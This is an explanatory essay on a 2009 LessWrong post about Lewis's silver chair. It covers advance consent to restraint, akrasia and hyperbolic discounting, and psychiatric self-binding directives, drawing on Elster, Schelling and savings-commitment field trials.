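# Yvain's "Silver Chairs, Paternalism, and Akrasia": Consenting in Advance to Restraint

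## The post and the story of Prince Rilian's chair

"Silver Chairs, Paternalism, and Akrasia" is a post of 9 April 2009 on LessWrong, a community blog about reasoning and decision-making that was then in its first months. The title refers to C. S. Lewis's children's novel *The Silver Chair* (1953), in which a prince asks some visitors to leave him tied up no matter what he says, and then begs them to let him go. The visitors have to decide whether to obey the earlier self who asked for restraint or the later self who wants to get out of it. Philosophers have long discussed this problem, and it also arises in psychiatric practice.

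The post's author appears to be dclayh, although it is sometimes attributed to Yvain, the pen name of the psychiatrist Scott Alexander. LessWrong Wiki's *All Articles*, an index of early posts and their authors, lists this post under dclayh and more than twenty others from the site's first weeks under Yvain. The post received a modest score of 34 points from readers' votes. Volunteers summarized many posts for LessWrong Wiki's *Less Wrong/Article summaries*, but not this one. The post links to an essay on weakness of will that had appeared on the site less than two weeks earlier, which is the most likely source of "akrasia" in its title.

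### The hour in the chair

In the novel, two English schoolchildren, Eustace and Jill, and their guide Puddleglum, a gloomy marsh-dweller, are searching for Rilian, the lost heir to the kingdom of Narnia. Deep underground they meet a courteous young knight who adores the queen who rules there and remembers nothing of his life before her. He explains that he is under an enchantment. For one hour every night his mind changes and he would attack even his dearest friends, and after that his body turns into a serpent's. So every night the queen's servants tie him to a silver chair until the hour is over. He knows all this from the queen and her people, because he remembers none of it afterwards.

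Just before the fit, he warns his guests that he will probably beg, threaten, and appeal to whatever they hold most dear. He says they must not listen, because they are safe only while he stays in the chair. The visitors do not want to meet a madman or a serpent, so they promise one another not to touch the cords, whatever he says.

When the hour comes, the man in the chair now says that this is his sane hour, that he is under a spell for the rest of the day, and that he would stay sane if he could get out of the chair now. He remembers Narnia. He pleads and threatens, but the three keep their promise until he asks them in the name of Aslan, the great lion who sent the children on their search. Aslan had told Jill that the lost prince would be the first person on their travels to ask them for something in Aslan's name. Frightened, the three argue and then cut him loose. He is Rilian and he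 is sane, and he promptly hacks the chair to pieces.

The visitors never work out which of the two men is telling the truth. Puddleglum half expects the prisoner to kill them all but thinks they have to follow Aslan's sign anyway. The scene is more useful as a puzzle without the sign, because an ordinary bystander wouldn't get one.

The small share of time Rilian spends sane also counts against him. Mikalatos's *The Silver Chair* (2020), an essay about the novel, describes him as spending ten years under the witch's control with one hour of sanity a night. For the other twenty-three hours he is sincere and easily offended. When Eustace tells him that his lady sent the travellers off for giants to eat, he answers that he would kill Eustace for saying so if the boy were older, and recites her virtues. Mikalatos also points to Lewis's remark that the deeper the enchantment goes, the surer its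 victim feels of being free of it. So the knight's confidence that he is sane is very weak evidence, and the visitors have no way to tell it from the confidence of a sane man.

### Why Ulysses had it easier

The standard example of binding oneself in advance comes from Homer's *Odyssey*. Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He has his crew plug their ears with wax and tie him to the mast, and he orders them to tighten the ropes if he asks to be released. When he asks, they tighten the ropes, and the ship sails past the Sirens.

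Almost everything about that case helps the crew. Ulysses gives his order with a clear head and good information, since the sorceress Circe has warned him about the song. The crew know what will disturb his judgment and roughly how long the effect will last. They also have wax in their ears, so they can't hear him argue.

Rilian gives his visitors the same sort of instruction. He is just as calm as Ulysses and describes his begging before it starts, but he is enchanted when he makes the request. He is relying on what the witch has told him, and honouring the request would help her, because the chair is how she keeps him. A rule of always obeying the earlier self works on the ship because Ulysses happens to be sane when he gives his orders. The rule fails for Rilian because his later self is the sane one.

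Ulysses and the knight both use *precommitment*, which means acting now to remove or penalise an option that one expects to want later. A person can do this alone. Seneca tells how Julius Caesar burned letters that other men had written to his enemy Pompey, so that Caesar would never find out whom to be angry with. Yvain's *Applied Picoeconomics*, a LessWrong post from June 2009, recommends writing down an oath and swearing it aloud, with as much ceremony as one can tolerate.

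A *Ulysses contract* is a request that other people restrain you later and ignore your objections when they do. Reason Foundation's *commit yourself* gives a comic example from the film *Young Frankenstein*, in which Gene Wilder's doctor tells his assistants to lock him in a room with the monster and keep the door shut no matter how he begs. Caesar could not reverse his commitment by arguing, because what he had burned was gone. The doctor's assistants can still open the door, so while he shouts they have to keep deciding that he doesn't mean it, or that it doesn't matter if he does.

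*Paternalism* is limiting a person's choices for that person's own good. Pomona College's *Dworkin on paternalism*, a set of course notes on the philosopher Gerald Dworkin, gives nearly the same definition but speaks of policies that aim to reduce someone's opportunities. Prospect's *The nannyish state* compares paternalism to a parent's treatment of a child. Sailors who tighten the knots on a struggling Ulysses for his own good seem to fit the definition, but they are also following his orders, and parents do not usually restrain a child on the child's orders. Whether the sailors are paternalists depends on a disputed question, which is whether the choices that count are those of the Ulysses who gave the orders or the Ulysses who is struggling.

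The main reason Rilian gives his visitors for leaving him in the chair is their own safety. Tying a man up so that he can't kill you is self-defence, and the case for it doesn't depend on whether he asked for it. To use the story to ask only about paternalism, we have to drop the serpent and suppose that the prisoner endangers nobody but himself.

Within days of dclayh's post, LessWrong's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, addressed the wider question in "Beware of Other-Optimizing". According to the LessWrong Wiki's summary, he warns that aspiring rationalists vastly overestimate their ability to improve other people's lives. Having power over someone makes this worse, because the helper then concludes that the person isn't trying hard enough.

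### Akrasia and the murder pill

*Akrasia*, the last word of the title, is harder to find in the story. Bermúdez notes in *Self-Control, Decision Theory, and Rationality* that this Greek word has become the standard term for weakness of will. It means acting against one's own better judgment. Neither version of Rilian does that, although one of them has false beliefs. The knight thinks he ought to be in the chair and submits to it, while the prince thinks he ought to be out of it and tries everything he can to get out.

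The essay that dclayh linked to is ciphergoth's *Akrasia, hyperbolic discounting, and picoeconomics* (2009), a short introduction to the psychologist George Ainslie and his book *Breakdown of Will*. Ainslie takes economists' account of how separate parties settle their conflicts and applies it to a single person, treating the person at different times as the separate parties. He calls this approach picoeconomics.

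The theory starts from the observation that people and animals give a reward less weight the further off it is, roughly in inverse proportion to the delay. This produces preference reversal, a switch between two options that happens only because one of them has come near. In the essay's example, ciphergoth, looking a month ahead, would rather wake up fresh than sit up all night reading LessWrong comments. When the evening arrives, the comments are close and the morning is still some way off, so ciphergoth now prefers the comments.

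For ciphergoth this makes the future self something like an opponent, and the essay illustrates the point with a *murder pill*. Suppose you know that on a certain date someone will force you to take a pill that makes you want nothing more than to kill as many people as possible. You might frame yourself for a crime, hoping to be in prison when the pill takes effect. People who fight akrasia do the same on a smaller scale, ciphergoth says, as when an alcoholic moves to a town where nobody sells alcohol. Ainslie calls this "a relationship of limited warfare among successive selves".

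Moving house is the drastic option. Ainslie also discusses ordinary resolutions, which the essay says work better when they draw a bright line that we can't pretend not to have crossed. But he is wary of willpower too, because bargaining between selves can end in conduct that serves neither our short-term nor our long-term interests. None of these remedies involves a bystander. The drinker's new neighbours have made him no promise, and they don't have to refuse him anything because the shops there don't sell alcohol.

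Commenters found a real weakness in the essay. ciphergoth had defined akrasia as acting against one's own long-term interests, and a commenter objected that this isn't the same as acting against one's judgment. A man who wholeheartedly prefers near-term rewards to later ones is imprudent but not akratic, while someone who fails to do what they believe morality requires is akratic even if their long-term interests aren't involved. The same commenter asked whether Ainslie's theory was meant to cover murder pills at all, or only cases where both selves have the same ultimate values and one needs help following through. The answer was that it covers only the changes of mind that we can foresee because of how we discount the future.

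Under that answer, the pill illustrates something outside the theory. The distinction also matters for the bystander. The drinker in the dry town presumably still wants, on his bad evenings, to be a man who doesn't drink, so whoever keeps the bottle from him can claim to be on his side. The man who has taken the pill no longer has any such wish. Stopping him is easy to justify, but because it protects the people he would kill.

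Rilian is much closer to the pill than to the drink. The witch's magic has changed both his loyalties and his memory, and nearness and delay play no part in the change. His case also reverses the pill case. Suppose the pill has already taken hold but wears off for an hour each night. The murderer knows this and asks his friends to lock him up for that hour in case he does something he would regret, such as confessing. He could defend the request with everything ciphergoth says in favour of taking precautions against one's future self, because the argument supports whichever self speaks first.

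Perhaps one could instead count how many of a person's past and future selves agree with a choice. Aurini, another commenter on the essay, began by doubting that a present self should have much authority over a future one. A child who saved ten dollars for ten years to buy every Ninja Turtle figure in the shop would grow into an adult who didn't want them. But Aurini allowed that some choices are plainly bad, such as getting drunk the night before a traffic court hearing, sleeping through it and having to pay the fine. Every self before and after that night agrees that it was a mistake, and the one that disagrees is an aberration.

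This test works fairly well for hangovers, but it favors the wrong Rilian, because for ten years he has been enchanted for twenty-three hours a day and himself for only one. Counting his life before the witch might reverse the result, but his visitors know little about that life, and for most of the day he doesn't remember it either.

In a 2007 post called "Self-deception: Hypocrisy or Akrasia?", Yudkowsky had suggested another way of choosing sides. As LessWrong Wiki summarises the idea, if the part of a person that talks says it wants to become more rational, other people can ally themselves with that part even while the person's actions contradict this. This suits the drinker, who argues for sobriety but drinks anyway. It doesn't help with Rilian, because both of his selves can talk, and each can readily explain why the other would say what he says.

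## The case for keeping to the earlier request

In *Ulysses Unbound*, a lecture on the politics of self-binding, Pelc (2026) asks graduate students how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust. A good first answer is that only the earlier Ulysses knew about the other. When he gave his orders, he knew that he would soon try to countermand them, and why. His shouting therefore gives the crew no evidence about whether the orders were wise, since he would have shouted either way.

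On this view, a bystander who keeps the ropes tight is carrying out the person's own decision. The earlier self foresaw the change, thought about it calmly and agreed to be restrained and to have any later pleas ignored. Releasing the prisoner would be interference, because it would replace that decision with the bystander's judgment. And if bystanders always gave in to such pleas, nobody could make this kind of arrangement, and Ulysses could not have heard the Sirens and survived.

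*Fluctuating capacity and advance decision-making in Bipolar Affective Disorder* (Gergel and Owen, 2015) discusses precedent autonomy, the idea that what people want while they are autonomous outranks what they want while they aren't. Anyone who appeals to this idea has to show both that the earlier self was autonomous and that the later self is not. Rilian's visitors couldn't show that he was autonomous when he made his request, because he was enchanted at the time. In ordinary temptation, the difficulty is showing that the later self isn't autonomous. A man who wants a drink at nine in the evening has usually not lost his reason, so holding him to what he said at noon requires some other reason to rank his earlier wish above his later one.

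### Elster's conditions for self-binding

The social theorist Jon Elster took up the problem in the title essay of *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979). Elster (2009), in *Preface and Acknowledgments*, to a later book, describes the essay as an attempt to characterise precommitment and illustrate it from human and animal behaviour. Elster's Ulysses is not fully rational, since a fully rational man wouldn't need the ropes. But he isn't just carried along by his desires either, because he gets by indirect means what a rational man would get directly. Elster calls this imperfect rationality and sets five conditions for it to count as binding oneself:

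1. The person decides something now in order to make it more likely that they will carry out another decision later. A smoker who refuses to buy more cigarettes meets this condition, but one who leaves the packet at home by accident doesn't.
2. If the act changes the later options, it must not simply add to them. Saving money so as to have more choices next year is not self-binding.
3. The act has to set off some causal process in the outside world. Resolving to be strong is not enough.
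4. The person must find it easier to bind themselves now than they would find it to carry out the later decision unaided.
5. Binding oneself means doing something, as opposed to leaving something undone.

The demand for an outside causal process raises a problem when bystanders are involved, because they can still change their minds. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron considers a drinker who gives a friend his car keys and tells him to keep them. Waldron then imagines that the drinker's baby falls ill at a party where everyone else is drunk or has no licence, which raises the question of whether the friend should still refuse to return the keys.

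On a normal evening, a stubborn friend seems to serve the drinker about as well as a locked box, since he wanted the decision taken away from him. This doesn't settle the case of the baby, because the drinker predicted that he would be drunk and demanding but did not predict a medical emergency. The bystander can ignore a plea as uninformative only to the extent that the drinker foresaw it when he made the earlier request.

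Elster later explained why an earlier self might have authority over a later one. In 1979 he came close to saying that societies bind themselves with constitutions as Ulysses bound himself with ropes. By 2000 he had withdrawn this, partly because the people who write a constitution mostly bind others. He also argued that an individual, though divided, has one part that can plan for the long term and restrain the impulsive parts, while no group within a society has a comparable claim to speak for the whole. So the earlier self has authority because it plans for the whole person, not just because it came first. This supports the man's request at noon, since he is considering both what he will want at nine and how he will feel the next day.

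People guard against more than passing desires. Elster's *Ulysses Revisited* (2009) lists passion, changes of preference and two kinds of inconsistency over time. The remedies include removing an option, making it more expensive, delaying access to it, and avoiding learning that it exists. Caesar used the last of these when he burned Pompey's letters.

### How a preference reverses

Ainslie's theory covers inconsistency over time, and it shows how a person can change their mind without learning anything new or losing any mental ability. On his website, Picoeconomics, Ainslie contrasts two ways of discounting future rewards. Economists have usually assumed exponential discounting, which takes off the same percentage for each day of waiting. Ainslie holds that experiments support a hyperbolic curve, which is very steep close to the reward and flattens out further away. A common formula for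 it is

V = A/(1 + kD)

where V is the present value of a reward, A is its size, D is the delay in days and k is how steeply the person discounts.

Suppose that k = 1 and that someone can have either 50 on day 10 or 80 on day 12. On day 0 the smaller reward is worth 50/11, or about 4.5, and the larger is worth 80/13, or about 6.2. The person prefers to wait for the 80. The values then change as follows:

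| Day | Value of 50 on day 10 | Value of 80 on day 12 | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.5 | 6.2 | 80 |
| 7 | 12.5 | 13.3 | 80 |
| 8 | 16.7 | 16.0 | 50 |
| 10 | 50.0 | 26.7 | 50 |

If t is the number of days left before the smaller reward, the two values are equal when 50/(1 + t) = 80/(3 + t), which gives t = 7/3, or about 2.3 days, when both rewards are worth 15. The person prefers the 80 for more than seven and a half days, then prefers the 50 for the last 2.3 days, although neither reward has changed. If the larger reward were 150 or more, they would never switch.

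Exponential discounting doesn't produce this reversal. If the person discounts rewards by 10% a day, the larger reward is worth 80 × 0.9² = 64.8 on day 10, when the smaller is worth 50. On day 0 the two rewards are worth about 22.6 and 17.4. The ratio is about 1.3 on both days, because each passing day raises both values by the same proportion. Someone who discounted by 30% a day would prefer the 50 throughout. That person is impatient, but their preference never changes, so they have no reason to ask anyone to restrain them.

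The hyperbolic curve also gives some reason to side with the earlier self. On day 0 the formula divides the two rewards by 11 and 13, which are nearly equal, so the comparison mostly reflects the rewards' sizes. On day 10 it divides them by 1 and 3, so a small difference in timing outweighs a large difference in size. Someone who minds the two-day wait for its own sake could still object.

How badly the person wants to be let out is no guide to whether they should be. On day 0, they would give up at most about 1.6 units to rule out the smaller reward. On day 10, they would give up as much as 23 to get it back, so a bystander who went by strength of feeling would always release them.

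The experiments on Picoeconomics show the same pattern. Pigeons offered a smaller helping of food or a larger one four seconds later took the smaller when it was immediate, but shifted to the larger as the delay before the smaller rose from zero to twelve seconds. Most people who preferred $50 to a later $100 also switched to the $100 when the $50 was further off, both among patients treated for substance abuse and among other adults. Ainslie acknowledges rival explanations, including one that adds a spike of immediate appetite to an otherwise exponential curve, but thinks they fit the data less well.

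Some pigeons learned to peck a key whose only effect was to stop the small reward from being offered later. This is a small problem for anyone defending the earlier self, because the birds presumably have no insight into their own impulsiveness. Choosing in advance to remove an option therefore doesn't prove that anyone has reflected on it, and the bystander still needs to know how the earlier self reached the decision.

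Ainslie also warns that relying on other people doesn't help with impulses a person can hide, and that it works badly when the other people share the impulse or exploit the person they are supposed to be helping.

### Yvain's month of studying

In *Applied Picoeconomics*, Yvain tried the theory on his own study habits. He had almost never opened a book after school hours. He wrote an oath to study for two hours a day for a month, and swore it by various fictional deities. The oath defined studying precisely enough to exclude watching television with an open book in his lap. It also listed the occasions that would release him, such as a relative in the emergency room, and allowed him five days off a month without a reason.

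He reports that he kept to the terms exactly, after earlier resolutions had ended in "apathy and failure". Studying came to feel like work with a deadline. The release clauses deal with the sick baby problem, since he decided in advance which emergencies would count, so he didn't have to argue about them when tempted. The time limit meant a badly drafted oath would expire before he had to break it.

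This is one person's report on one month, and nobody checked it. Yvain knew its limits and asked readers to announce their own oaths before starting, so that a later count would include failures as well as successes. Viliam_Bur, a commenter on the post, described a familiar pattern in which a new method works perfectly for days, or occasionally months, and then stops working for good. A month is too short to rule that out. The oath also isn't full precommitment under Elster's conditions, because nothing outside Yvain's head would have stopped him from closing the book.

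### Self-binding directives

A similar case arises in psychiatry, where someone else must decide whether to keep to the earlier request. A *self-binding directive* is a written request, made when a person is well, for treatment during a future episode even if they then refuse it. It suits illnesses that come and go, such as bipolar disorder, in which people may be well for long periods between episodes of mania or severe depression.

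According to Ruhr University Bochum (2023), ordinary compulsory care can come too late for these patients. The law usually requires a risk of significant harm to health, and a manic patient may spend a great deal of money before meeting that standard. In a directive, the patient describes the early signs that should lead to admission, perhaps ones a partner or friend would notice. When those signs appear, clinicians can act on the patient's own criteria without waiting for the situation to become dangerous.

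van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues (2023), in *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*, interviewed people in the Netherlands with experience of legally enforceable directives: seven patients, thirteen professionals and one policy expert. One patient said that without a directive nobody could admit them in time, because they never become dangerous enough. Another had used the directive to rule out a hospital where they knew too many people. A psychologist described a patient whose stay could double in length if medication was delayed, and who had therefore asked to have it as soon as possible.

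The policy expert had seen directives work without force, because having one gave patients enough peace of mind to continue treatment. These findings are encouraging, but the researchers found the patients through clinicians who already worked with directives, so the sample may well leave out people who had bad experiences with them. The interviewees did report problems, including instructions that staff couldn't carry out, documents that nobody could find in a crisis, and uncertainty about when to activate the directives.

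### What patients in the UK thought

*Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* (Gergel, Das and colleagues, 2021) reports a much larger survey, though its respondents were mostly judging an idea rather than a document they had used. In October 2017 the charity Bipolar UK emailed the survey to the 20,134 people on its mailing list. It asked whether it was a good idea to have a "self-binding statement" saying that the person wants their advance care plan respected even if they no longer agree with it during an episode. Of the 932 people with bipolar disorder whose answers the researchers used, 719 (77%) said definitely or probably yes, 120 were neutral and 90 said no.

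The researchers then analysed 565 written explanations. Supporters wrote 463 of these, and 411 supporters (89%) said that illness distorts their thinking. They mentioned avoiding harm, specialists' usual argument for directives, much less often. One supporter, who already gave staff permission to detain them if necessary, wrote, "It gives back the power to me." Support was no weaker among the 193 respondents who had experienced formal detention, of whom 165 were in favour.

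About half of the 65 opponents raised practical difficulties, such as a plan going out of date. Twenty-six said their thinking when unwell was still valid. One of them described being happy and productive when manic, and feared that a psychiatrist would press for treatment anyway. Another wrote, "Even when I'm mad, I'm still a human". Some opponents wanted clinicians to have more freedom in a crisis and saw a directive as red tape.

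A neutral respondent asked how anyone would know that the author was of sound mind when writing, or that nobody had befriended them for their money. Rilian was in nearly this situation with the witch. In Louisiana, a clinician must certify a person's capacity when that person drafts an advance directive for mental health care, but not for physical health care. Gergel and colleagues think people with bipolar disorder in remission understand their illness better than this rule implies.

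The survey can't show how popular directives are among patients generally. Only 5.61% of the mailing list completed it, including carers, and the respondents were mostly white British, female and well educated. The wording also matters, because the question began by saying that some people think such a statement is a good idea, and it didn't mention force. The written answers probably make support look a little stronger than it was, because only 31% of neutral respondents gave a usable explanation, compared with 64% of supporters. The results are better evidence that many patients see their earlier self as the one to trust and can explain why.

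### The objection that this is still coercion

The United Nations Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities has called for an end to both capacity assessments and involuntary treatment. It regards decision-making capacity as a flawed concept that depends on social and political context, and holds that taking away a person's legal right to decide because they lack capacity is discrimination. If the committee is right, a patient's earlier consent can't authorize anyone to restrain them later.

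Gergel and colleagues reply that the same committee says all disabled people have the right to plan in advance. Many patients want to use that right to arrange their own compulsory treatment, and a ban would prevent them from exercising the autonomy the committee wants to protect. This is a strong reply on behalf of someone who has freely signed, but it doesn't help justify treating anyone else by force, since 463 supporters can't consent for 65 opponents. The man who values his mania can decline to sign.

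A person may sign a directive and then change their mind while still thinking clearly. Some theorists would enforce the directive anyway. Most of the survey's respondents seemed to assume that it would apply only once the patient had lost the capacity to decide about treatment, and precedent autonomy requires the same condition. A directive limited in this way is useful after a patient has lost capacity but before they become dangerous enough for ordinary compulsory care. If the spending starts while the patient can still decide, clinicians have to wait until the patient loses capacity before enforcing the directive.

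*Self-binding directives in psychiatric practice* (Stephenson, Gieselmann and colleagues, 2023) reviewed fifty articles on the arguments for and against directives. According to King's College London, the researchers want pilot projects that use this capacity-based model, with informed consent, a capacity assessment, help with drafting and independent review. These safeguards would make a mistaken restraint less likely, but each assessment or review takes time, and the patient asked for a directive to get treatment early.

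### The law in 2026

The Netherlands introduced a law on self-binding directives in 2008 and replaced it with a new framework on 1 January 2020. These directives let patients make a legally enforceable request for compulsory care. Van Melle and colleagues found that few people complete a directive and that clinicians rarely provide compulsory care based on one. Many professionals don't know about the directives, and the process of getting legal authorisation is long and complicated. A draft amendment on Internetconsultatie.nl, the Dutch government's consultation site, keeps the directive.

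England and Wales give more legal weight to refusing treatment in advance than to requesting it. Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, a person can make an advance decision to refuse treatment, although mental health law can override it. They can also write a statement of what they would want, but Gergel and Owen note that this is essentially non-binding and wouldn't authorise compulsory treatment. Hindley, Stephenson and colleagues (2019), in *Why have I not been told about this?*, explain that compulsory psychiatric treatment falls under a separate law, the Mental Health Act 1983, which is based on the risk of harm rather than on capacity.

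Parliament has since reformed the 1983 Act through a new Mental Health Act, which became law on 18 December 2025, according to the Royal College of Psychiatrists' *Mental Health Bill (England and Wales) receives Royal Assent* (2026). Section 44 of the new Act introduces the "advance choice document", a written statement of a person's decisions, wishes or feelings about psychiatric admission, detention or treatment, made while they have capacity, for a time when they don't. Health bodies will have to tell people about these documents and help them write one where the bodies think it appropriate. In doing so, they will have to consider the particular benefits of writing one within a year of leaving hospital.

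Section 44 was not among the provisions that took effect on 18 February 2026, and Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Mental Health Act resources* gives no timetable for the rest. In April a health minister said the year's priority was revising the code of practice (Parallel Parliament, *Mental Health Act 2025*, 2026). Dalley, Woods and Crackett, in *Preparing for the Mental Health Act 2025*, a July 2026 guide for charities, expect the reforms to take ten years to phase in.

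Section 44, once in force, will give clinicians no new power to admit someone because they requested it in their document. The Dutch patient who never becomes dangerous enough for ordinary compulsory care could write the same request in England, but staff would need separate legal grounds to act on it.

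## The case for listening to the person who asks for release

A person writes a self-binding directive while well, but is in a very different state when detained under it. The simplest reason to listen to this later self is that he has to live through the detention. He may also know things the earlier self could only guess at, such as how much the restraints hurt or that his child has fallen ill. And he may be the saner of the two, as Rilian was when he was bound to the silver chair.

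In *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command* (1982), the economist Thomas Schelling asks what a friend or a stranger should do when someone wants help against their own later wishes. He mostly sympathises with the earlier self, but he has doubts.

### Ahab and the hot iron

Schelling opens with a scene from an early film of *Moby Dick*. A whale has taken off Captain Ahab's leg, and three sailors hold him down while the ship's blacksmith comes to burn the stump closed. Ahab begs them not to. He isn't delirious, he knows what will happen if nobody treats the wound, and he says clearly what he wants. They go ahead anyway, and afterwards he shows no sign of resentment.

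Schelling first thought this was an easy case, because in Ahab's place he would thank the sailors later. Then he began to wonder what the thanks would prove. If you hurt one man to save another, the second man's gratitude doesn't show that you did right. And if the patient recovered, thanked you, and then heard that his other leg needed the same treatment, he might well want to take back his thanks, in case you thought he wanted it done again.

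Schelling tentatively concludes that he can't tell whether an hour of extreme pain is more than a life is worth. Many economists think there is no way to measure one person's pleasure against another's pain, and he finds it just as hard to weigh the pain of the man under the iron against the benefit to the man who gets to live. He still sides with the Ahab who wants to live, but admits that he is taking sides rather than calculating an answer. When he tries to make the comparison properly, he gives in to the pain, so he stops trying.

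This complicates the claim that distance gives the earlier self a clearer view. Distance may help him compare two rewards, but it also keeps him from feeling how hard the restraint will be to bear. Schelling notices the same bias in himself when he sides with the person who sets the alarm clock against the one who won't get up. He writes only when he is awake, so the one in bed never gets to give his side. The survey of people with bipolar disorder has a similar problem if most of them answered it while they were well, which seems likely.

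Many cases are still easy. You shouldn't leave a man freezing to death in the woods, even if he is too drowsy to feel the cold and tells you to leave him alone. When a friend has asked you to keep him from driving drunk, you usually feel you owe something to his sober self, who will want an explanation tomorrow. But Schelling points out that bystanders have their own interests. He would help keep a violent drinker sober for the sake of the man's wife and children, even if he believed the man's true self came out only when he was drunk. So a case may seem easy partly because we prefer the company of one of the selves.

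### When both selves are authentic

The hardest case in the lecture is a patient who pleads every night to be allowed to die, but each midday is relieved that nobody took the plea seriously. The night self may be in agony that the day self forgets, or it may be caught in a nightmare and not realise that it ends at dawn.

Schelling suspects that looking for the authentic self is the wrong approach, because "both selves can be authentic". The bystander then has to be fair to two selves who want opposite things. If only one is authentic but nobody can tell which, the bystander has to weigh the risk of wrongly believing the plea to die against the risk of wrongly believing the plea to live.

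Elster sides with the self that plans ahead, which works for most temptations but less well for another of Schelling's examples. A man makes you promise to let him die in certain gruesome circumstances, whatever he says at the time. When those circumstances arrive, he asks to be released from the promise, saying he couldn't have known then what he knows now. But he had warned you that terror might make him refuse the death that would end it. Both accounts are plausible, and you can't tell which is true from knowing which self planned ahead.

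Derek Parfit's *Later selves and moral principles* (1973) treats personal identity as psychological and physical continuity, which comes in degrees, so an old commitment may bind a much-changed person less. Futility Closet's *Persons and Promises* (2016) retells one of his examples. A young Russian socialist signs a document giving away the land he will inherit. He can revoke the document only with his wife's consent, and he makes her promise to refuse if he changes his mind. He later does, and she decides that the man who could release her from the promise no longer exists. Her decision seems to favour the earlier self, but if the older man really is someone else, the young one has given away another person's land. *Parfit and the Russians* (1989) argues that living by Parfit's view may be far harder than he allows.

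### Do actions show what a person wants?

One might try to avoid these problems by judging people by what they do rather than what they say. The economist Bryan Caplan thinks that much talk of weak self-control is for show. A drunk who has lost his family says he was a fool, because people judge an unrepentant sinner more harshly, but he keeps drinking. Caplan's 2014 Econlib post cites StickK, a website where people stake money on keeping their resolutions. The site reported about $17 million at stake, which Caplan calls an abject failure by national standards. He doubts that smokers care much about quitting if they won't take a weekly cheek swab to keep themselves honest. On this view, people ask in advance to be restrained because they are expected to, and their later request for release is the honest one.

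Yvain had already answered an earlier version of this argument in *Would Your Real Preferences Please Stand Up?* (2009). He had tried techniques against procrastination without telling anyone, which suggests he wasn't doing it to impress people. He calls Caplan's view the Cynic's Theory and contrasts it with the Naive Theory, in which the drinker really wants to stop but something unconscious takes over his actions.

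Yvain argues that the two theories describe the same facts. Both hold that the conscious mind determines what the drinker says and the unconscious mind determines what he does. They disagree only about which of these to call his real preference. Yvain sides with the conscious mind, because it has experiences and moral views and is at least capable of reasoning. He also doesn't see why low demand for stickK should support Caplan, since whatever keeps a man from studying could also keep him from signing up for a website that would make him study.

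This is a good reply to Caplan, but it supports the earlier self less than it seems to. Yvain's drinker never says he would rather drink, but a man begging for release is speaking consciously, often at length. If conscious wishes are the ones that count, the bystander faces two that contradict each other.

### Why Mr. Hyde gets out

Under United States law in 1982, as Schelling describes it, a person's current request mostly overrides an earlier one. Schelling can't go to a "fat farm", a residential weight-loss camp, and legally bind the management to hold him when he asks to leave. He can agree that they get no fee unless they keep him, but he can't sue them afterwards for letting him go. Similarly, Dr. Jekyll, the respectable half of Robert Louis Stevenson's divided man, may ask someone to lock him up, but that person has to open the door when Mr. Hyde, the vicious half, asks to be let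 out.

The legal reason is that a promise needs a recipient, who can always release the person who made it. If you promise yourself never to smoke again, you are the recipient, so you can let yourself off whenever you want a cigarette. A man who thinks he needs discipline can get round this by joining the army, which will hold him to his enlistment because it has its own interest in keeping him.

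Schelling thinks that because freedom includes the freedom to bind yourself to other people by contract, perhaps it should also include a way to bind yourself for your own good. He imagines people volunteering for a list of customers whom bars may not serve, or signing a contract that lets a clinic hold them until they have gone thirty days without smoking. Even then, he wants someone to check why the person being held is screaming. The staff may ignore the screams if the person only wants cigarettes.

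But he also lists dangers, and several of them favour the later self:

- The wrong self may get to the law first. Mr. Hyde could oblige Dr. Jekyll to keep a supply of the drug that turns him into Mr. Hyde.
- Circumstances change. A man who has sworn off tobacco may learn that he is terminally ill and might as well smoke.
- Other people may extract the promise. A Los Angeles judge offered a mother convicted of welfare fraud probation instead of six months in custody if she agreed to sterilisation.

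Schelling finds the last of these the strongest objection. Once people can make binding promises to themselves, employers, parole boards and spouses can start asking for them. He ends by recommending cautious experiments and expects a reasonable legal philosophy to take years or generations to develop. One proposal he mentions, letting patients authorise a psychiatrist in advance to commit them, is close to the directives Dutch law now enforces.

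### Two savings trials in the Philippines

One argument for obeying the earlier self is that he can foresee the later self. Two field experiments in the southern Philippines give some idea of how well people do this.

Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006), in *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, designed a savings account that clients of a rural bank could not withdraw from until they reached a date or a sum they had chosen, except in a few documented emergencies. It paid the same 4% interest as an ordinary account, so the restriction on withdrawals was its only special feature. The researchers surveyed 1,777 current and former clients, divided at random into three groups. Bank staff visited one group to encourage saving and offered them the account. A second group got a similar visit without the offer, and a control group got neither.

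Of the 710 people who received the offer, 202 (28%) opened an account. After a year, average savings at the bank had grown by 411 pesos (about $8) more in the group assigned to the offer than in the control group, about four-fifths of what they had saved before the trial. The estimate is imprecise, and the average advantage over the group that only got the visit could be due to chance. However, people assigned to the offer were 6.4 percentage points more likely than the visit-only group to increase their savings by over a fifth.

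In that year 110 of the date-based accounts matured, and in 109 cases the client rolled the savings over instead of withdrawing them. These later selves could have taken the money but left it in place, which is good evidence in favor of the earlier self's decision. The evidence would be stronger if the sums had been larger, since half of all the accounts held only the opening deposit of 100 pesos and gave clients little temptation to withdraw. Of the 62 clients who had chosen a target sum, only six reached it within the year. Ashraf and colleagues call the effect on welfare ambiguous, because a family may need money that it has locked away.

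In *When Commitment Fails* (2018), Anett John tested a stricter contract with a different bank and 913 people. Bank marketers encouraged everyone they could reach to draw up a savings plan, and offered them a free ordinary account with 100 pesos in it. They then offered a random half of the sample a contract that made the plan binding. Clients had to make a deposit every week or two, and anyone who fell three deposits behind paid a penalty to charity, which they had set themselves above a minimum. The marketers offered another quarter of the sample a locked account like the one in the earlier trial, and made no further offer to the remaining quarter.

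Judged by average savings, the penalty contract was a success. Of the 423 people offered it, 114 (27%) took it. By the dates on their savings plans, typically four to five months later, people offered the contract had saved an average of 429 pesos more than the control group, compared with 148 pesos more for people offered the lock.

But 63 of the 114 clients (55%) defaulted, at a cost of 150 to 300 pesos, or about a day's wage. Thirty-five of them made no deposits after the first, and 31 lost everything they had put in.

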